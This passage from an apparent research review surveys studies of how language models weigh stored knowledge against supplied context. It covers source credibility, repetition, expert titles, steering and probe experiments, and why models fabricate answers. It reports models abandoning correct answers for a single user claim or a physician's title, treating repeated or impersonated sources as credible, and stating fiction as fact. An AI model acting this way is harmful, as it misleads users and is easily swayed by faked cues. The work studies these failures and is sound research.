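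The researchers then looked for a single direction in layer 16 that carried this choice. They removed the instruction and set the activations along that direction to +6 for context or −6 for memory. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered "London" at one setting and "Paris" at the other. A version of the model fine-tuned on the task got 83% of pairs right this way, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The ordinary instruction-following model, which had never been trained on the task, got 73% right using the same direction and did much worse with the written instruction. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

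A single direction can control whether a model answers from memory or from the context, even if the model has no separate parts for the two. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) tested this in a Gemma model with 26 layers, using three kinds of input. Intervening on a layer's attention strengthened the recalled answer for all three kinds in only 6 layers, and intervening on its other main component, the feed-forward network, did so in only 1. The same component can push the model towards memory on one input and towards the context on another.

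A single scale from context to memory also cannot distinguish an answer that both sources support from one that neither supports. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) therefore used two directions, one for each source, in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*. In 83% to 96% of cases, setting the strength of each direction made the three models they tested give the same answer that written instructions would have produced.

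They also used the two directions to study fabrication. Human annotators had marked unsupported content in responses based on supplied documents. Memory made up 54% of the combined strength in responses with such content and 51% in the others, a gap too small to detect fabrication in a single response. Steering Llama-3.1-8B by weakening the memory component and strengthening the context component reduced hallucinated responses, as judged by another model, from 243 to 193 out of 450. Strengthening the context component alone reduced them to 221, a change that could be due to chance.

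These errors run against the undifferentiated-context hypothesis, because the model seems to have relied on its context too little.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when asked directly where an answer came from. Four OLMo and Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question and then labelled the answer's source as "context" or "knowledge". A model could work this out by rereading the document, checking the answer against its stored knowledge, or using some trace left over from answering.

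To distinguish these, the researchers edited the model's cache after it had answered but before they asked it about the source. The cache holds the values that each layer stores for every token so that later tokens can use them. Removing the document's entries, or replacing them with another document's, changed no reports in the main experiment, even though the models could quote the replacement. The models were therefore not relying on rereading the document when they reported the source.

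The researchers then copied in the entries for the question and answer from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document. Every report matched the run that the entries came from. A model that had answered "Paris" from memory, when its document was only a sentence about snow, now reported that the answer came from the document. Since the answer and the document had not changed, the report must depend on a trace of how the model had processed the question and answer.

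The same signal affects the answer itself. The researchers steered the two smaller models as they answered, always in the direction opposite to their instructions. Steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's. Steering towards the document switched 85% and 73%. Random directions switched at most about 4% of answers, except in the comparison for steering OLMo towards the document, where they switched 24%.

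This is the strongest evidence that a distinction between memory and context affects both what these models answer and what they later report. But the researchers kept only the runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report, so the results do not show how often such reports are accurate. They also used only one wording of the source question. And the trace may record that a relevant document was available rather than that the model used it.

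### Memory against a user and a document

Even when a model keeps memory apart from the context, its answer depends on how much weight it gives each. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The questions were multiple-choice and covered common sense and school mathematics. Each appeared in 13 versions: alone, with a right or wrong claim from a user or a document, or with a claim from both. The claims were single sentences, such as "The answer is bank, I assume" and "The answer is bank, documents say".

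For each model, they fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of a correct answer = *β*₀ + *β*(P)·P + *δ*(U)·U + *β*(U)·U·C(U) + *δ*(D)·D + *β*(D)·D·C(D)

P is 1 if the model got the question right on its own. U is 1 if there is a claim from a user, D is 1 if there is a claim from a document, and C is 1 if that claim is correct. A correct claim from a user therefore multiplies the odds by exp(*δ*(U) + *β*(U)). Dividing this by the corresponding figure for documents shows which source has more influence.

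The ratio averaged 0.895 and was below 1, in favour of documents, in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered it from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen family. The preference may not be general, since Li, Guo and colleagues report in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* that models favour users over retrieved text. It also nearly disappeared when the claims used more natural wording that fitted the question, with the average ratio rising to 0.97 on common sense and 0.99 on mathematics.

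Both kinds of claim were in the user's message, so the study compares two phrases rather than two roles. The ratio covers only correct claims, so it doesn't show which source does more damage when it is wrong.

By the same method, the models' own knowledge accounted for 44% of the total influence on average, and 77% in the GPT-4o family. These shares are probably too high. The figure for memory compares questions the model knew with questions it got wrong, while the figures for users and documents compare a correct claim with no claim. Comparing correct claims with wrong ones would have given the outside sources a larger share.

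In a second set of measures, when a model was right on its own and then saw a wrong claim, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the source. When it was wrong and saw a correct claim, it accepted the correction 78% to 90% of the time. Li and colleagues call a model impressionable if it keeps its correct answers less than half the time and accepts corrections at least half the time. Between 67% and 96% of the models were impressionable, again depending on the dataset and the source.

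The researchers then fine-tuned two models, either on the plain questions or on a mixture of all 13 versions:

| Model | Training | Keeps a right answer against a wrong claim | Accepts a correct claim after a wrong answer | Accuracy with wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 25% | 86% | 16% |
| | Plain questions | 38% | 79% | 27% |
| | Mixture | 59% | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 18% | 92% | 11% |
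| | Plain questions | 31% | 88% | 21% |
| | Mixture | 67% | 65% | 52% |

Some of this improvement came from the models changing their answers less often in general, since they also accepted fewer correct claims. But they also got better at distinguishing correct claims from incorrect ones. Before training, Qwen3-8B accepted 92% of corrections and abandoned 82% of its own right answers, a gap of 10 percentage points. After training on the mixture, it accepted 65% and abandoned 33%, a gap of 32 points. For Llama, the gap grew from 11 points to 24. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by about two points at most, so the training did little harm elsewhere.

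### Does the separation govern the answer?

Models of roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters keep memory and context apart, at least for short factual questions. Probes can distinguish the two sources when they do not conflict, and changing the signal often changes which source the model uses to answer. However, when Afendulev and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards memory, nearly half of its answers stayed the same.

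The separation also does not stop models from disregarding what they know. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which, over 60% of the time, six models disregarded answers they had learned when a passage preceded the question, even if the passage was irrelevant. The effect depends on the prompt. Afendulev and colleagues instructed models to use their own knowledge when the document was irrelevant, and the models did so and correctly reported it at least 81% of the time.

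The distinction between memory and supplied text is the wrong one for the undifferentiated-context hypothesis, because it groups a user's question, a stranger's web page and the model's own earlier guess together as context. A model could always tell memory from context and still give the web page as much weight as the user. The three-source study suggests that the problem is often how models weight their sources. The models had the right answer available, but most of them abandoned it for a single sentence from someone else.

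The distinction is also little help with closed-book fabrication, because a "from memory" label covers both a date the model learned and one it made up. Brink and colleagues ran their probes on a set of questions with no supporting passage, and the probes classified 95% to nearly 100% of the answers as coming from memory. Models of this size get many such questions wrong, so those answers must have included a good number of inventions.

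## How models weigh sources of unequal credibility

A model that abandons a correct answer because of one sentence from someone else might do so regardless of who wrote the sentence, or only when the writer seems credible. If the model treats all context alike, the weight *w* in the formula above is the same for a government register and an anonymous account. Researchers can test this by attaching different names to the same facts.

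### Preferences between kinds of source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters choose between conflicting sources. They used 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, so no model could know the facts from training. For each entity, they made pairs of tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, with 7,440 pairs in all. Using tables kept writing style from affecting the comparison. A table could name an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user as its source. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to choose between the two details.

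The measure compares the model's answer with and without the names:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

The subtraction removes any bias the model already had towards one of the details. The result would average zero over all pairs if the model ignored the names.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without, and 11 of them preferred both governments and newspapers to both private people and social media users. Overall, governments ranked first and newspapers second, followed by private people and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom used it, and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources as before. The literal claim that all context counts alike is therefore false, at least for these models.

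### Repetition can outweigh the source

The preference is easy to reverse, however. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

| Social media claim | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

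All the models switched to the social media claim when the table appeared twice, even when both copies came from one user. They kept to the government's version when a single table named both users. The models therefore responded much more to repetition than to an additional source. Even claims with no source mostly beat a claim from a named source once the unsourced claims appeared twice.

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that repeating an assertion has a bounded effect, and that some answers never change however often the prompt repeats the alternative. This suggests that models do not treat each copy as independent evidence. If they did, every copy would multiply the odds again, and enough copies would overturn any answer.

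People show a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, when they rate a statement as more accurate because they have seen it before. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), Griffin and colleagues found the effect in an OpenAI model in 2023. That model is no longer in use, and the paper cautions that the result may not apply to newer ones.

Some newer models distinguish copies from new evidence when the prompt says where each report came from. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which observers made records and messengers passed them on. Repeating a report changed the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by 2 percentage points, and having another messenger relay the same record changed them by 6. When the second messenger's report came from a separate record, the change was 59 points. For GPT-5.4, the separate record changed choices by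 75 points. Schuster and colleagues used older models and did not tell them that identical tables might share an origin, so either difference could explain the better result.

### Training a model to discount copies

Schuster and colleagues first tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the models' original ranking of the sources.

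They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, using a frozen copy of the same model as its teacher. Each training example had a version in which both tables appeared once and a version in which one of them appeared twice. The student learned by minimising

loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher on single, student on single) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher on single, student on repeated)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term preserves the original preferences. The second trains the student to answer the repeated version as the teacher answered the version without repetition.

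The training examples used only newspapers and private people, while the test used government agencies and social media users. When a prompt about credibility was added, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, in contests between a government agency and an unnamed source. The model's preference for the agency fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, which is 72.5% of its original size. Against social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

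The student had never trained on these kinds of source, so it had learned something general about copies. But the copies were exact, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have worked in such a simple setting. It is harder to discount a copy while giving full credit to an independent source that happens to agree, and the training examples contained no such independent sources.

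### Familiar names

Models learn the reputations of real sources during training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of articles with the same meaning but different publishers, and asked which was better. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed with one another.

Some of these preferences are sensible. Models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% for papers on computer vision. Others depend on how the prompt describes the source. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in only 53% when it gave its handle on X. Models also responded differently when the prompt gave the year a source was established instead of its equivalent age in years.

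Khan and colleagues then used real news about 3,855 events, with an article on each event from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which ones the models selected, and telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the effect. The names therefore sometimes outweighed the articles' content. But nobody had established which article was best, so the swap doesn't show that the names led the models to worse choices.

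Ashkinaze and colleagues had outside ratings of the news sites they used. Over 670,000 trials, the models responded more to a site's popularity than to its reliability, though both effects were small. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that their benchmark separates two errors. A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly but fail to use that judgement.

A source's name in a prompt is only a claim about where the text came from. Shapira and colleagues gave models the same wrong answer either from a lookup tool or from a user who said the tool had returned it. Most of the recent frontier models they tested were swayed nearly as much by the user's report as by the tool itself.

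The label "your own answer" seems to matter less. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found that it raised reliability ratings by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale across 40 model versions. When the answer was wrong, models corrected it every time, whether the prompt attributed it to them or to another assistant. These errors were evidently easy to correct, so the result is weak evidence of how models handle the obscure facts on which snowballing depends.

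### Expert authority

Two studies by overlapping teams examined how models process expert titles. The earlier one, *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), gave 11 open-weight models exam questions followed by a hint such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B". Without a hint, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of one set of medical questions right. A wrong hint attributed to a first-year medical student lowered this by 2 percentage points, and one attributed to a board-certified physician lowered it by 36. A correct hint attributed to the physician raised it by 38 points.

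Some deference of this kind is reasonable, because physicians are right about medicine more often than first-year students. But the model deferred too much, since the hint came with no argument and the model had often worked out the correct answer without it.

Mammen and colleagues also built a steering vector from writing style, without titles, by taking the average difference in activations between correct answers written like an expert's and like a novice's. Removing this vector made models less susceptible to wrong hints from a named physician, and adding it made hints from low-status sources more persuasive. An expert's title and an expert's tone therefore seem to act partly through the same internal signal. However, the paper reports no comparison with a random vector, so the evidence for a shared signal is incomplete.

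The later study, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), traced the effect of the same kind of hint through the layers of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a wrong hint from a physician cut accuracy to between 15% and 34%. The study used a logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. The hint had no measurable effect until a late layer (28 in Gemma-2-9B), where the hinted answer suddenly overtook the correct one.

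They then trained probes to read the correct answer from the model's activations on prompts without a hint, and tested them on prompts with one. On questions where Gemma changed its answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

The evidence does not support such a strong claim. A probe at a late layer may detect only the answer the model is about to give, in which case it would fail whenever that answer changed. One of the paper's own examples also counts against erasure, because Gemma still had the relevant knowledge but its answer did not follow from it. Asked about a diabetic patient, it correctly reasoned that the patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, which listed bicarbonate as high.

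The results of the two studies also conflict on whether a general authority signal exists. Joswin and colleagues found that a vector computed separately for each question could reproduce 63% to 82% of the changed answers, but that the average of these vectors did no better than a random vector. Mammen and colleagues got their results with an averaged vector. They found steering most effective in the middle layers, whereas Joswin and colleagues intervened at the late layer where the answer flips. A general expertise signal in the middle layers might have turned into support for a particular answer by the late layer, but neither study tested this.

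### Text that sounds methodical

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models check an expert's evidence or respond only to how it sounds. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read a workplace chat in which four sources gave estimates of the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company retains. Across versions of the chat, one source, an analyst, gave an estimate alone, with a suitable method, or with a suitable method and statistics. In other versions, the statistics were impossible or the method was jargon from an unrelated field.

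They measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's and *c* is the average of the other sources that take a side. The index is 0 when the model's estimate matches that average and 1 when it matches the analyst's estimate. In one trial, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. The analyst's sample of 2,400 would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, not 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response called the interval suspicious but still gave an estimate of 52% to 55%, for an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

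When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, the analyst's estimate had much more influence if it came with a suitable method than if it was a bare claim. Valid statistics increased this influence further, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. Jargon from the wrong field added almost nothing. Pradhan and Goley take this as evidence that models respond to the register of good analytical writing. The models may instead have correctly judged that the wrong field's methods did not suit the question, and failed only to check the numbers.

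Models sometimes fail to discount a flawed claim even when they can spot the flaw. When the models reviewed the retention claim by itself, they identified the impossible interval 95% to 100% of the time. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in fewer than a third of trials, and often endorsed the analyst anyway. In a marketing scenario, the impossible figure was a *p*-value that only a specialist would recognise as too small. No model identified that flaw more than 23% of the time even in isolation, so there was little reason to expect them to discount the figure in the chat.

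Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist that named the exact statistical checks to perform. They conclude that it produced only blanket scepticism, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures are more encouraging than that:

| Model | Impossible statistics, before and after | Valid statistics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
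| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

The gap between valid and impossible statistics grew from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. These models discounted everything more, but they also got better at telling the two apart. The checklist required knowing the flaw in advance, so it shows what the models can do but is not a practical defence.

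### What the model computes while reading the chat

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on two 32-billion-parameter models to see which of these signals exist inside them. They fitted each probe in one scenario and tested it in another, so that it could not score well by matching particular words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, a probe for whether the method was suitable scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, while a probe for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56. But when the same claims appeared outside the chat, possible and impossible statistics could be separated with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88.

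These last scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted a probe that was consistently wrong as a success. Some probes did point the wrong way in a new scenario, which suggests that the models have no single signal for impossible numbers. Even with this scoring, the separation nearly disappeared inside the chat.

The researchers used causal tracing to test whether the analyst's presentation drives the estimate. They added noise to the words of the presentation, which disrupted the estimate, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see where the estimate recovered. In the lower layers, it recovered most when they restored activations at the presentation's words. In the upper layers, it recovered most when they restored activations at the final position, where the model produces its answer. The recovery curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly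 identical. When other sources agreed with the analyst, the presentation had little effect on the estimate.

The tracing shows that the wording of the analyst's message affects the estimate, but it does not show that the effect depends on the signal the probe reads. The researchers switched off the model's reasoning for this test, so the results describe its immediate response. Even so, the probes suggest that the models did not discount impossible numbers in the chat because they mostly did not check them there.

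### Ranking sources without rejecting them

The same models can seem good or bad at judging sources, depending on whether a more credible source is present. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), a benchmark of media literacy, uses generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. Each document carried a web address or other label for its supposed source. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were instructed to ignore untrustworthy sources.

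When a reliable and an unreliable document gave contradictory answers, OpenAI's o3 usually gave the reliable one's answer. When *Britannica* contradicted fan fiction, o3 gave *Britannica*'s answer 97% of the time. When only the fan fiction contained an answer, o3 should have said that it did not know, but it repeated the fictional figure in 99.8% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on this task, did so in 71%.

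These results contradict each other less than they appear to. The entities were invented, so training gave the model no reason to prefer any figure, and even a very small weight on the fan fiction makes its figure the most likely answer. The model should not have answered. A model can therefore rank its sources correctly and still state fiction as fact, because it applies no minimum standard of credibility.

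In a third task, the models had to summarise a reliable and an unreliable document without using facts from the unreliable one. When the unreliable document came from one of the three least trustworthy kinds of source, o3 included such a fact in 41% to 56% of its summaries, and Gemini in 5% to 25%. In one case, Gemini described a piece of fan fiction in its reasoning as creative writing to use with caution, but its summary still mentioned a grant programme that existed only in that story.

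Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models learn to distinguish sources mainly by style because their training documents are unlabeled. Consistent with this, Gemini's error rate on contradictions rose from 9% with the synthetic documents to 24% with real news, where Reuters articles and articles from unreliable sites resemble each other more than an encyclopedia resembles an anonymous rant. When asked, Gemini still rated Reuters as more trustworthy.

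### Noticing without acting

Zhang and colleagues measured this gap between judging a source and using the judgement. In their scenarios, two observers disagreed; one had been correct in 7 of 8 reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked models, in separate sessions, which observer had the better record and which report to accept, then swapped the two records. If nothing else separates the reports, Bayes' rule favours the observer with the better record, so a model following it would change its answer every time the records were swapped, an effect of 100 points.

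| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Size of the effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 8 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 1 point | 44 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 6 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 1 point |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0 points |

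All seven models could identify the more reliable observer, but the effect of reliability on their choices ranged from none to total. The order of the reports affected Qwen3.5-27B's choices far more than which observer had been right before.

The questions came in separate sessions, so a model might compare the records only when asked. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts in plain prose raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points. Structuring the same facts and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64 points. So the model could use the records but seldom did so unprompted. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout.

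Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, looked for a similar gap in longer conversations about health, finance, technical safety and the environment, with over 50,000 evaluations of individual turns. Documents accumulated over four turns, and some were misleading. The third turn asked the model to reconcile the conflicting evidence, and the fourth asked what to do. Among four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, those that acknowledged the contradiction more often were no more likely to give safe advice. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged it most often, in 51% of cases, and an automated judge rated 67% of its recommendations as dangerous. Mistral-7B acknowledged it in 12% of cases, and the judge rated 18% of its recommendations as dangerous.

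Both measurements are poor. The judge overstated danger almost threefold compared with human raters. The test for acknowledgement relied on keywords, and "however" alone produced 41% to 68% of the matches. Errors this large can hide a real association. Yu and colleagues therefore had people label 450 pairs of responses, and the rate of dangerous advice still differed by no more than about 2 percentage points between conversations with and without an acknowledgement. The human labels make the finding more credible, although 450 pairs spread over several models could miss a moderate effect.

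When the prompt allowed the models to express uncertainty, Llama-3-8B acknowledged the conflict 92% of the time, up from 24%, but the judge rated slightly more of its advice as dangerous. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged the conflict 87% of the time and gave roughly half as much dangerous advice, an improvement that human raters confirmed. Getting a model to mention a conflict may therefore make its advice safer, but not reliably.

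Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the step between recognising a danger and choosing an action. A simpler explanation is that noticing a contradiction does not show which document is wrong, so a model can truthfully report that two documents disagree and then follow the misleading one because it sounds more authoritative. The observers' records in Zhang and colleagues' study are a cleaner test, because the models could identify the better source and still did not favour it.

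### Which version of the hypothesis survives

Models differentiate between sources of fact, but often more by name, tone and repetition than by reliability. This fits the version of the hypothesis in which models rely on cues that outsiders can imitate, much as they use style as a cue to role. Anyone can put the name of a government registry above a table, write like an analyst or post the same claim twice. These cues have some value, since government registries are usually more accurate than anonymous accounts, but they fail when someone has a reason to fake them.

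The evidence for this version is strongest for open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters, and for tasks where a model has to judge reliability for itself. When the prompt states how often a source has been right, some frontier models respond strongly to that information, and GPT-6 Sol followed the source with the better record every time. So a general claim that language models cannot weigh sources by reliability would be wrong.

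It also remains possible that some models have the right information but do not use it, though this explanation covers two different faults. In the workplace chat, the models seem not to have checked the statistics at all, so a prompt that made them check could help. More checking would not have been enough for Gemma, which had already worked out the correct physiology when it chose the physician's answer. It also needed to give its own conclusion more weight than the physician's title.

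## Why models fabricate when nothing in the context misleads them

A model may answer a bare question about an obscure person's birthday with an exact date, even though the question contains nothing misleading, such as a physician's title or a repeated table. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The wording had removed the usual hint that the answer is on record. The strongest rival to the undifferentiated-context hypothesis explains such inventions by the statistics of training and the way developers grade answers, without reference to who wrote what.

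### Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

The statistical argument concerns base models, which have learned only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues assume, in the model's favour, that everything in its training data is true. They then compare writing statements with a yes-or-no test of whether a statement is valid. Half the items are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones.

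Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It accepts a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above a threshold of 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If the model accepts an error, the error's probability is above the threshold, so the model will sometimes write it. Rejecting valid statements also leads to written errors, though less directly. A calibrated model gives the statements it rejects the same total probability that they have in the training data. The valid ones can make up very little of that total, because each is below the threshold and there are few of them, so the rest falls on errors.

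Adding up the two effects gives a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses / possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training distribution. Training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by rescaling those probabilities.

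Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If δ is zero, the rate of wrong answers is at least 2 × 10% − 2/364, or about 19.5%.

### Facts that appear only once

No rule predicts a birthday from a name, so a model can know the date only if it has seen it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often questions will concern unseen dates with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The probability that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further questions of the same kind will concern birthdays that never appeared. The unavoidable errors fall on these unseen birthdays, since a model can memorise even the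 ones it saw only once.

The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, includes a correction for the number of training examples, *N*:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 / (number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With 100 million examples, 20% of them seen once, and δ at zero, the model gets at least 18.0% wrong. With 1 million examples, the bound guarantees only 7.7%, so the simpler rule that the error rate is at least the share seen once holds only for very large numbers of examples. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this bound.

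The proof does not depend on who wrote the training text or the prompt, so the bound also applies to a model that tracks every source perfectly. But it does not make fabrication inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate, though it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text. The theorem explains why base models fabricate, but not why assistants still do so after further training partly meant to stop them.

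### Why guessing survives further training

Kalai and colleagues attribute fabrication to the way models are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average, while "I don't know" scores none. Even a date picked at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores more on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications.

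They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points:

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would lose four points on average, and one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

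The evidence for this half of the argument is weaker. The survey shows that common tests reward guessing, but Kalai and colleagues did not compare how often the same model fabricated after training under both kinds of grading.

### A default refusal and what suppresses it

Assistants sometimes decline to answer, and two groups have examined how this works inside a model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Google's small Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to known names, such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown ones, such as "Turquoise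 Submarine" and an invented player called Wilson Brown.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

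The researchers found these features in the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, so chat training seems to have connected refusal to an existing signal. The signal also affects recall. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, retrieve facts about a named entity. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, these heads attended less to the name.

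In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used circuit tracing, which replaces some of the model's components with more interpretable ones and maps how features affect one another. When given an unfinished plain-text sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku completed it with "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

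In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. When Haiku is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the known-name and known-answer features, so Haiku answers "Basketball". Batkin's name leaves the "can't answer" features active, so Haiku declines to answer. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they inhibited those features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

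This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but has learned too little about the person to answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually produced a refusal. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study reporting this experiment, Haiku said it could not name a paper.

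The Karpathy example is a single case, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The features they found are therefore only part of the mechanism. Still, the account fits well with the statistical one. A base model guesses by default, and later training adds a refusal that a familiar name can switch off.

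### Familiarity without refusal

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports larger effects in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. The prompts covered famous, obscure and invented Polish athletes, 42 of each. Steering the model's activations along a single familiarity direction, towards "unfamiliar", raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering them towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead.

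Random directions of the same strength never caused a refusal, but they reduced the output to nonsense, so they are a poor control. The steering also continued throughout the answer. The experiment shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that the model's own familiarity signal normally does so when it reads the question.

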